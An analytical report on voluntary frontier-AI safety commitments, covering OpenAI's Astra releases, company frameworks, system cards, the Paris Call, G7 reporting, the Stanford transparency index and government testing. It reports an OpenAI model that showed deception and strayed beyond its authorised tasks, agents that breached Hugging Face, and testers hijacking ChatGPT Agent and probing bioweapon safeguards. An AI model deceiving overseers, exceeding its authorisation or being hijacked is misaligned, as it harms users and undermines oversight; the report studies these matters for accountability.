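OpenAI tests each model to see whether it has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Failing a hacking test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because of the possibility, without waiting for proof.

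OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its safety overview for the model lists tighter isolation of the systems used for development, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and could block even internal use.

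On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get access within days. OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical, but it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides.

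The framework seems to have changed what OpenAI did that August, since the company tied the extra testing and the pause on internal work to the possible Critical rating. The Hugging Face breach in July also influenced the company, which reports that it paused some of Astra's training for two weeks afterwards. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

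### Who published a framework

By the time the French summit closed on 11 February 2025, ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework, if xAI's draft counts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments cannot explain why those three frameworks exist. The South Korean company Naver followed in June 2024. The other six (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) all published in the first eleven days of February 2025. The deadline in the commitments very probably determined when these six published, though some of them might eventually have written a framework anyway.

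The deadline had little effect once it had passed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists 12 frameworks from the 20 signatories: the ten above and those of Magic and Nvidia. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The index lists IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still counted the same 12 companies.

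The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard by asking whether each of the original 16 companies had done everything it promised. It found that most had not. Its press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), names Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among those that fell short. Mistral AI had published nothing, but METR's index includes both Meta and xAI. xAI's draft applied only to future models. The company promised a finished version by 10 May but published it on 20 August.

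METR's December comparison shows what the published frameworks leave out. The table gives the number of frameworks that contain each element.

| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
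| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out full capability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Only six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The core of what the companies promised in Seoul was to combine thresholds with conditions for halting both deployment and development, and only these six of the 20 signatories had done so. This count is lenient, since a framework can contain an element but describe it too loosely to rule anything out.

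The companies' thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological threats against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Microsoft's High level for biological weapons includes meaningful help to someone with a science education in making a known weapon, which is close to OpenAI's test. It also includes meaningful help to a PhD-level expert in making a new one. A model that crosses one company's threshold might stay below another's. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so if a rival has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own adds nothing unique.

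### Late and missing system cards

A framework describes what a company intends to do. Outsiders need a model's system card to find out whether the company did it for that model, and several models released in 2025 came without one.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Safety document | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February, 23 days later | It had completed safety tests before the launch |
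| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April, 22 days later | The release was experimental, and a card would follow at general availability |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August, 42 days later | An adviser said the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities |

Google defended itself by calling the model "experimental", but members of the public were already using it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind answered that it was keeping them and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. The commitments require "public transparency" but set no deadline for publishing a particular model's results. Google could therefore publish three weeks later than would normally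 be expected without clearly breaching the text.

OpenAI had a better argument for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1, because it did publish one for o3, a more capable model, and a weaker model should add less danger. But the company itself decides whether a model is at the frontier, and it has less work to do if it decides that the model is not.

xAI's delay is the hardest to defend. Grok 4 was the company's most capable model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the release publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability tests. For six weeks, outsiders had no way to tell what the tests covered or how the model had done.

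A late card can delay important information even when the company tested the model on time. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that, before it added safeguards, models like deep research were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A biosecurity official would want to know this on the day of the launch.

### Frameworks that their authors can rewrite

Companies can also change a framework when it becomes inconvenient. All 12 frameworks provide for revisions, with good reason, because developers discover new risks and better tests. Google DeepMind used a 2025 revision to add harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks its framework covers, but other revisions have loosened the rules.

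When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added a clause saying that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the risk had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

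The argument for the clause is reasonable. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere without protection, one company's strict safeguards prevent little harm and may send customers to the less careful product. But the clause also makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on its least careful rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could drop to 75% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with a similar clause could then cite both companies to justify weakening its own safeguards.

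Anthropic has loosened its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more than once. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for that model, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. The bigger change came in February 2026. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new policy no longer committed it to do so regardless of what other developers did. It also separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public reports on risk.

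Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave the frontier to less careful ones, which could make the world less safe. This may be true, but it was just as true in May 2024, when Anthropic and 15 other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. They made no exception for a company whose rivals carried on. Google DeepMind, in its framework of February 2025, warned from the start that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable".

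These reservations reflect a weakness that economists would expect in a promise without a penalty. A company is most likely to want to relax its framework when following it would hurt its business, and it can do so without anyone's permission. Public embarrassment is still some deterrent. California's SB 53 adds a legal one by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though they still write those frameworks themselves.

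### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The model could do more complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

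The framework appears to have worked as intended, since OpenAI had set a launch date for a model and stopped the launch because of a bad test result. OpenAI gave up a product it wanted to sell, which is evidence against the view that frameworks are only publicity, although it is less clear that the framework was the reason for the decision.

The Preparedness Framework's three tracked categories do not include deception or a tendency to exceed instructions. These failings can matter under the framework if they undermine a safeguard, but it sets no threshold for how much deception is acceptable. The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed may have come from outside the framework. After its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened what it calls its alignment "thresholds". The breach gave the company an obvious reason to test its next model for similar behaviour, even without the Seoul commitments.

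OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers who let an agent work on their code or accounts with little supervision do not want it to mislead them or do things they have not authorised. The delay also cost OpenAI relatively little, because it had a new flagship to sell in the meantime, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

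Politics also favored a delay. OpenAI made its announcement the day before it signed the new White House accord, while regulators were paying close attention to the July breach. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another breach by its agents could have damaged the sale. But investors also dislike delays, so a company that wanted to impress them might have released the model instead.

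The best argument that safety concerns carried real weight is that OpenAI held back despite competition. In August, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes, OpenAI paused some work on its models just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. In September, OpenAI delayed a model while its closest rival was under no such restraint, even though OpenAI's 2025 clause had suggested it would relax its standards when rivals did less.

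The public evidence does not show which of these explanations is correct. OpenAI could help by publishing the pass mark for its alignment tests, the date it set the mark, and the model's results. If it set the mark before testing GPT-6.1 Astra and then followed it, that would be good evidence that it was following a rule. If executives looked at the results and decided case by case, the decision may still have been right, but it would be weak evidence of what they would do with a similar result when a delay would cost much more.

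### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Developers signed two more international texts, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026. The table compares them with the Seoul commitments.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris Call, November 2026 | Dumfries House, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 10 on the day of signing | Participants named, but no list of signatories |
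| Deadline | Framework due by February 2025 | None | None |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | None | None |
| Stopping a model | No development or deployment if risks stay above the threshold | A working way to shut models down | No stated conditions |
| Outside checks | Companies explain how outsiders take part, if at all | Companies support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None |
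| Publication | Frameworks and how companies apply them | Evaluation findings in a standard format | No reporting duty |

President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten company signatories were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The declaration stayed open for new endorsements, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

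Only five of the ten companies had made the Seoul commitments. One was Mistral AI, which METR did not list, as of December 2025, as having published a safety framework. The new declaration names the Seoul commitments as groundwork for cooperation but does not address whether companies kept them, so Mistral could sign it without explaining what had happened to its earlier promise.

The Paris Call goes further than Seoul in some respects. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders could compare models much more easily than they can with 12 differently worded frameworks. Developers also promised mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. That would have been relevant to the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents belonged to a company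 that was still testing them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories recognised the value of sharing information about serious cyber incidents and control incidents, though they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

The Paris Call does not say when a company must use a shutdown mechanism, and it sets no shared limit on risk. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The declaration's strongest sentence commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. This could matter a great deal in a country that has such standards, but elsewhere it will have no effect until the authorities establish or recognise some.

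The Dumfries House Principles are broader still. King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises private discussions of international affairs, developed the text with them in confidential talks and published the ten principles on 4 December. Several concern work, education, the environment and the fair sharing of AI's benefits. The one closest to the Seoul commitments is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". No developer would deny this, and it does not specify when prudence requires a company to stop.

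It is unclear who has agreed to the Dumfries House Principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) reports only that people from these companies and Amazon took part, and quotes an OpenAI executive who "welcomed" the result. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories. A company accused of breaking the principles could reply that it never signed them.

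The Ditchley Foundation states that it did not aim to prescribe a system of regulation, so it would be unfair to judge the principles as a failed attempt at one. Some of the detail under the principles is specific enough to use. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes a provision for appeals to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions in fields such as health, justice, education and security. A patient whom an AI system has refused treatment can find out whether such an appeal exists by asking for one, but nobody is responsible for collecting the answers patients receive.

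## Published transparency reports under the G7 framework and the Stanford index

Safety frameworks and system cards are hard to compare because each developer decides what to cover and how much to reveal. Two schemes try to get comparable information from many companies. The OECD publishes companies' answers to a shared questionnaire on behalf of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and several other universities score companies on how much they disclose. Companies can decline to take part in either scheme, though the index researchers may score them anyway.

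### The G7's 39 questions

The G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. That December they adopted a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It recommends 11 actions, including reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The code initially had no system for monitoring whether companies followed it. In March 2024 the G7 decided to create one with the OECD's help. The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026).

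The 39 questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* fall under seven subjects.

| Subject | Questions | Example of what the OECD asks |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How the organisation tests whether a model is fit to leave development |
| Managing risks and information security | 8 | How it restricts access to unreleased model weights |
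| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes the results of its safety evaluations |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it reports information about incidents publicly |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Research and investment | 4 | What research it pursues to reduce social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports education about AI |

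Some of these questions are broad. One on information security has five parts, ranging from protecting trade secrets to detecting insider threats. The original questionnaire set no page limit, and nearly all the answers were free text. Companies could write about one model, the whole organisation, or both.

### Who has answered

Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025. The OECD simplified the questionnaire in May 2026, published 31 new reports in October and added four more in November. On 30 November 2026, the OECD's list of submissions included many but not all of the leading Western developers.

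| Organisation | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| IBM, Meta, Mistral AI, xAI | No | No |
| All organisations | 25 | 35 |

No Chinese developer has reported. Many of the listed organisations use AI or advise others about it but do not train frontier models. They include the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean school that has reported twice.

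Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 reported again in 2026. The nine that had not done so by the end of November include Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. The first-round rules required a new report at least every 12 months, but the OECD now only invites organisations to update their reports annually.

Governments seem to influence who takes part. Nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japan, which launched the process, and none came from France. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the revised questionnaire, ten French organisations reported.

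At that launch, more than 50 organisations pledged to complete the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Only about 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not. Anthropic reported but was not on the list of pledges. The OECD sets no binding deadline and accepts reports at any time, but organisations have until 15 January 2027 to be included in its next analysis.

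Some developers could not take part in the first round, when the OECD accepted organisations only from its member countries, members of the Global Partnership on AI, and countries that had signed up to its AI recommendation. Bogen and colleagues list 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations appeared to be ineligible. One is the United Arab Emirates, home to G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which both made the Seoul commitments. Meta and xAI have never reported, although as American companies they were eligible under this rule.

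### What the OECD checks

In the first round, OECD staff checked that each organisation came from an eligible country, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but not whether the answers were true. Each organisation had to attest that its information was accurate to the best of its knowledge. For the current version, the OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them.

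Under the first-round rules, the OECD could remove an organisation from its page of participants for knowingly giving inaccurate information or for not acting as its report described. But OECD staff did not examine the substance of the reports, so someone else would have had to notice the mismatch and tell them. Removal would also have put the organisation in the same position as Meta, which suffers no obvious penalty for never having joined.

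### Anthropic's answer on incidents

One of the OECD's 39 questions asks whether and how an organisation shares information about AI incidents with others, and whether it also reports such information publicly. In its April 2025 report, Anthropic (2025) referred readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. It added that it had signed an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability.

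The agreement is a partial answer, because it shows that Anthropic had a channel for telling other developers about problems. Anthropic did not say in its answer whether it tells the public. Readers have to follow a link to its website to find out, and Anthropic can edit the website at any time, so a reader in 2027 may find a different answer from the one Anthropic gave in 2025.

Most of Anthropic's ten-page report consists of similar references, but a few answers are more direct. For example, Anthropic stated that it publishes a system card or an addendum with every model release, a claim outsiders can check. Other companies wrote far more, and Microsoft's report ran to 60 pages.

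Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the 2025 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the questionnaire. They found most of the answers too general to verify. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The largest developers, which had the most to report, often relied on links to documents they had already published.

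This was partly because of how the OECD worded its questions. It often asked whether an organisation did something, so a company could truthfully answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining what the policy required. Organisations could also choose what their reports covered, which made them difficult to compare. Thirteen described company-wide practices, one concentrated on specific models, and ten covered both.

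Bogen and colleagues disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published their work, and that one of the researchers had since joined Amazon's cloud business. All three companies had submitted reports. The researchers' criticisms should not be discounted because of these ties, which could have made them more lenient towards the scheme.

The OECD (2025) drew a more favourable conclusion from the first round, announcing that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Its analysts relied on the companies' own reports and did not test any systems. The reports are good evidence of which practices companies consider worth mentioning, but much weaker evidence that those practices work.

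### The revised questionnaire

The 2026 version deals with some of these problems. It has separate routes for organisations that build models, build applications or use other people's systems. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026), several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so analysts can count how many organisations report a practice.

According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), 26 of the 31 organisations whose reports the OECD published in October build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks that agents create, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the model and the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. Assessing the model alone can miss much of the risk, because a model that can make payments from a company's bank account is more dangerous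 than the same model without that access.

These figures are more useful than the general descriptions of 2025, but they still depend on what companies choose to write.

### How the Stanford index works

The index researchers set their own standard for adequate disclosure. They score developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies can build products on) against 100 indicators. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

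Of the 100 original indicators, 32 concerned the resources used to build a model, such as training data, computing power and human labour. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) mentions one of these, which was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid to people who prepared its data. Another 33 concerned the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and the measures taken against those risks. The remaining 35 concerned how the developer distributed the model, what uses it allowed and how the model affected society. Companies could contest their scores before publication. Wang and colleagues borrowed the method to score the White House pledges.

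Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the third edition and how it differs from the first two.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100, several of them harder |
| Who compiled the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

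IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition. The next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses, and the three averaged 78. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

Much of the information the companies withheld was basic. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI no points in a group of indicators that includes one for disclosing a model's size, architecture, and input and output types.

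### Why the average fell in 2025

The researchers changed both the companies and the criteria between the two editions, so the fall from 58 to 40 does not by itself show that developers became much more secretive in 19 months.

Much of the fall in the average score is due to the change in which companies were scored. Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition were new: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, nine points below the 2024 average instead of 18. However, the 2024 average includes five companies that the researchers did not score again.

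The 2025 Stanford index required more detail for several indicators than the 2024 edition and added new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use their models and how companies monitor that use. These changes would have lowered some scores even if the companies had disclosed the same information in both years.

The nine companies that appeared in both editions faced the same change in criteria, so comparing their score changes with one another is more informative. IBM and Writer improved. Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six and OpenAI 14. Meta lost 29, falling from 60 to 31, and Mistral AI lost 37.

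Mistral AI prepared its own report in 2024 but left the work to the researchers in 2025, which may explain part of its drop. That can't explain Meta's drop, because Meta prepared its own report both times. Amazon and Google did too, and they lost very little under the same new criteria. Meta therefore probably did become less open, unless the new criteria happened to be hardest on the kinds of information it used to disclose.

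In a few cases, the researchers found that a company had stopped disclosing information it used to publish. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but did not do so for the model scored in 2025. Changes in the scoring rules cannot explain this. AI21 Labs still came third, so a company with a high score may disclose less than it used to on a particular subject.

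### What companies disclosed because somebody asked

The 2024 edition provides unusually good evidence that asking developers for reports leads them to disclose more. In 2023, the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024, they asked developers to report against the same indicators, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Every company that appeared in both editions disclosed something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information accounted for roughly half their points.

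If each new disclosure earned a point, the 2024 average would have been about 41 without them, close to the 37 of October 2023. The request therefore probably produced most of the increase. Some of the companies might have published the same facts anyway, but it is unlikely that they had all planned to do so within the same few months, in reports that followed the researchers' indicators. This is stronger evidence of an effect than the scores for the White House pledges, which included things companies had done before signing.

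Some of the new disclosures were easy for companies to make. Several companies earned points by explaining that they used no human labour to create training data, which revealed nothing awkward. Other disclosures were more substantial. For example, several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their flagship models.

The effect may not last without companies' cooperation. The researchers persuaded 74% of the companies they contacted to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% in 2025. They approached a different set of companies in 2025, which could explain some of the drop. But two of the nine companies in both editions also stopped preparing their own reports. One of them was Anthropic, which has answered the G7 questionnaire twice.

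There is less evidence that the G7 questionnaire changed anything. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* says that several participants found that preparing a report clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. That would be a benefit, particularly for a small company that had never written down its procedures. But outsiders cannot see these improvements in the reports, and the companies describing them had reason to praise the exercise. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies explain how their procedures have changed, whether or not the questionnaire was the cause.

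The reports by large developers may have added little to public knowledge because they relied so heavily on existing documents, though collecting those documents in one place saves readers time. A researcher could test how much was new by checking each factual claim in a 2025 report against the company's earlier publications, as the index researchers effectively did in 2024.

### Whether to rank companies

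The Stanford index ranks companies, while the G7 framework does not. Participants in the G7 scheme strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it could punish companies for being honest and discourage others from joining. A company that admits to five incidents might rank below one that admits to none, even if the second company simply kept worse records.

The fall in participation in the index is consistent with their warning but doesn't prove it, since the index also became more demanding. The G7 scheme, which has no ranking, also lost nine of its first 25 participants, though it added new ones.

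If outsiders cannot compare reports, a careful company gains little from disclosing more than its rivals. Bogen and colleagues point out that it may be less motivated to take part if outsiders cannot tell that its practices are better. Economists' reasoning about voluntary disclosure leads to the same concern, because silence damages a company only if people notice it. The index makes silence easy to notice by scoring each missing item as zero. It also avoids some of the unfairness that the G7 participants feared, because a company earns credit for disclosing a fact whether or not the fact is flattering.

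This pressure appears to have limits. Wan and colleagues observe that all five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 edition scored in the middle, and suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little reason to aim for a high one. xAI and Midjourney received low scores and do not seem to have been concerned about them.

Customers may have more influence. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points, on average, as the other nine for disclosing the resources used to build their models. A bank buying an AI system can ask where the training data came from and choose another supplier if it gets no answer. Someone using a free chatbot is much less likely to ask. But the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how much priority each company gives to transparency, and they do not expect market forces to make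 companies disclose much more about several of the subjects they are most secretive about.

The researchers say the 2023 edition of the index influenced a bill in the US Congress and the transparency requirements for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. If so, the index could also lead to disclosures by companies that would never answer a voluntary request.

### What a transparency score reveals about safety

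A high score means a company has disclosed a lot, which it can do even if its model is unsafe. Suppose one developer reports that its safeguards fail in 30% of attacks, while another has safeguards that fail in 5% but publishes nothing. The first would score higher on that subject, although the second has the safer product. Many indicators, such as those on wages and energy use, matter to the public for reasons that have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

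IBM earned 95 points on the Stanford index, although the governance practices it published after the Seoul summit did not address severe risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose safety frameworks did address them, each scored less than half as much. IBM's models may be less dangerous because they are less capable, but the score does not measure that either.

An organisation's answers to the G7 questionnaire are similarly limited. One that reports having an incident response plan may have an excellent plan or one that nobody has ever tested. The answer becomes useful when someone can compare it with what the organisation did during a real incident.

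Disclosure contributes more directly to safety when it lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Most companies in the 2025 index reported evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. This overlap matters because a model that has seen the questions can do well by remembering the answers. If a developer trains a model to refuse 500 dangerous requests and then tests it on the same 500, a perfect score is weak evidence of how the model will handle other dangerous requests. Only some of the companies let outside evaluators, who could have used new questions, examine their models before release.

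## Voluntary testing by governments, rivals and independent evaluators

Frontier developers have opened their models to testing by government institutes, private firms and, in one case, a direct competitor. Because developers can refuse, evaluators have to negotiate what they see, how long they have and what they may publish. Different terms can lead to different results for the same model.

### What the evaluator and the developer have to settle

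An evaluation protocol, the plan for a test, should settle seven questions before the test begins, because afterwards each side will know which answers suit it.

| Matter to settle | Example of a choice | Risk if nobody settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release version or one from two weeks earlier | The developer changes the model after the test |
| Access | An ordinary account or a model without safeguards | Refusals hide abilities that the model has |
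| Effort | The number of attempts, the tools and the computing power | A half-hearted attempt makes the model look harmless |
| Comparison group | Novices with the model against novices with a search engine | Nobody can tell how much the model added |
| Pass mark | The score that counts as reaching a capability threshold | Somebody picks a convenient mark once the scores are in |
| Publication | Whether the evaluator needs the developer's approval | Bad results stay private |
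| Power over release | Whether a bad result delays the launch | The developer launches anyway |

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* shows that test results can depend on how long evaluators let a model work on a problem. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government body that tests frontier models, and it worked on the experiment with Irregular, a company that tests AI security. They gave models hacking tasks with different budgets of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A larger budget lets a model work for longer. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took 50 million. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at five million tokens would have wrongly recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

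Larger token budgets also improve results on tasks other than hacking. The Decoder reports that success rates on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens.

A fixed budget is still useful because it lets evaluators compare models fairly over time. UK AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens to track progress in hacking. Even under that cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure the upper limit of either model's abilities.

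### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and the centre renegotiated the first two to match the administration's priorities.

NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, gives the main terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Government staff may test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST describes the result of the agreements as "voluntary product improvements" and better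 government understanding of AI, and mentions no power to delay a release.

The best public evidence of what such testing achieves comes from 2025. That July, the US centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. They found two previously unknown security flaws, which they at first thought were harmless because OpenAI's other defences blocked them. After further work, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself, and this attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

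OpenAI would have received a much more reassuring report if the testers had stopped at their first conclusion. The testers found this attack after customers already had the product, so "pre-release testing" can be a loose description.

The British institute's work with OpenAI began earlier in development. From May 2025 its staff tried to get past the safeguards against using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policies, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, OpenAI made repairs, and the testers tried again. This continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI does not date each repair,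 but some presumably came before the launches.

UK AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end of testing. Finding an attack that would work for any dangerous request took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

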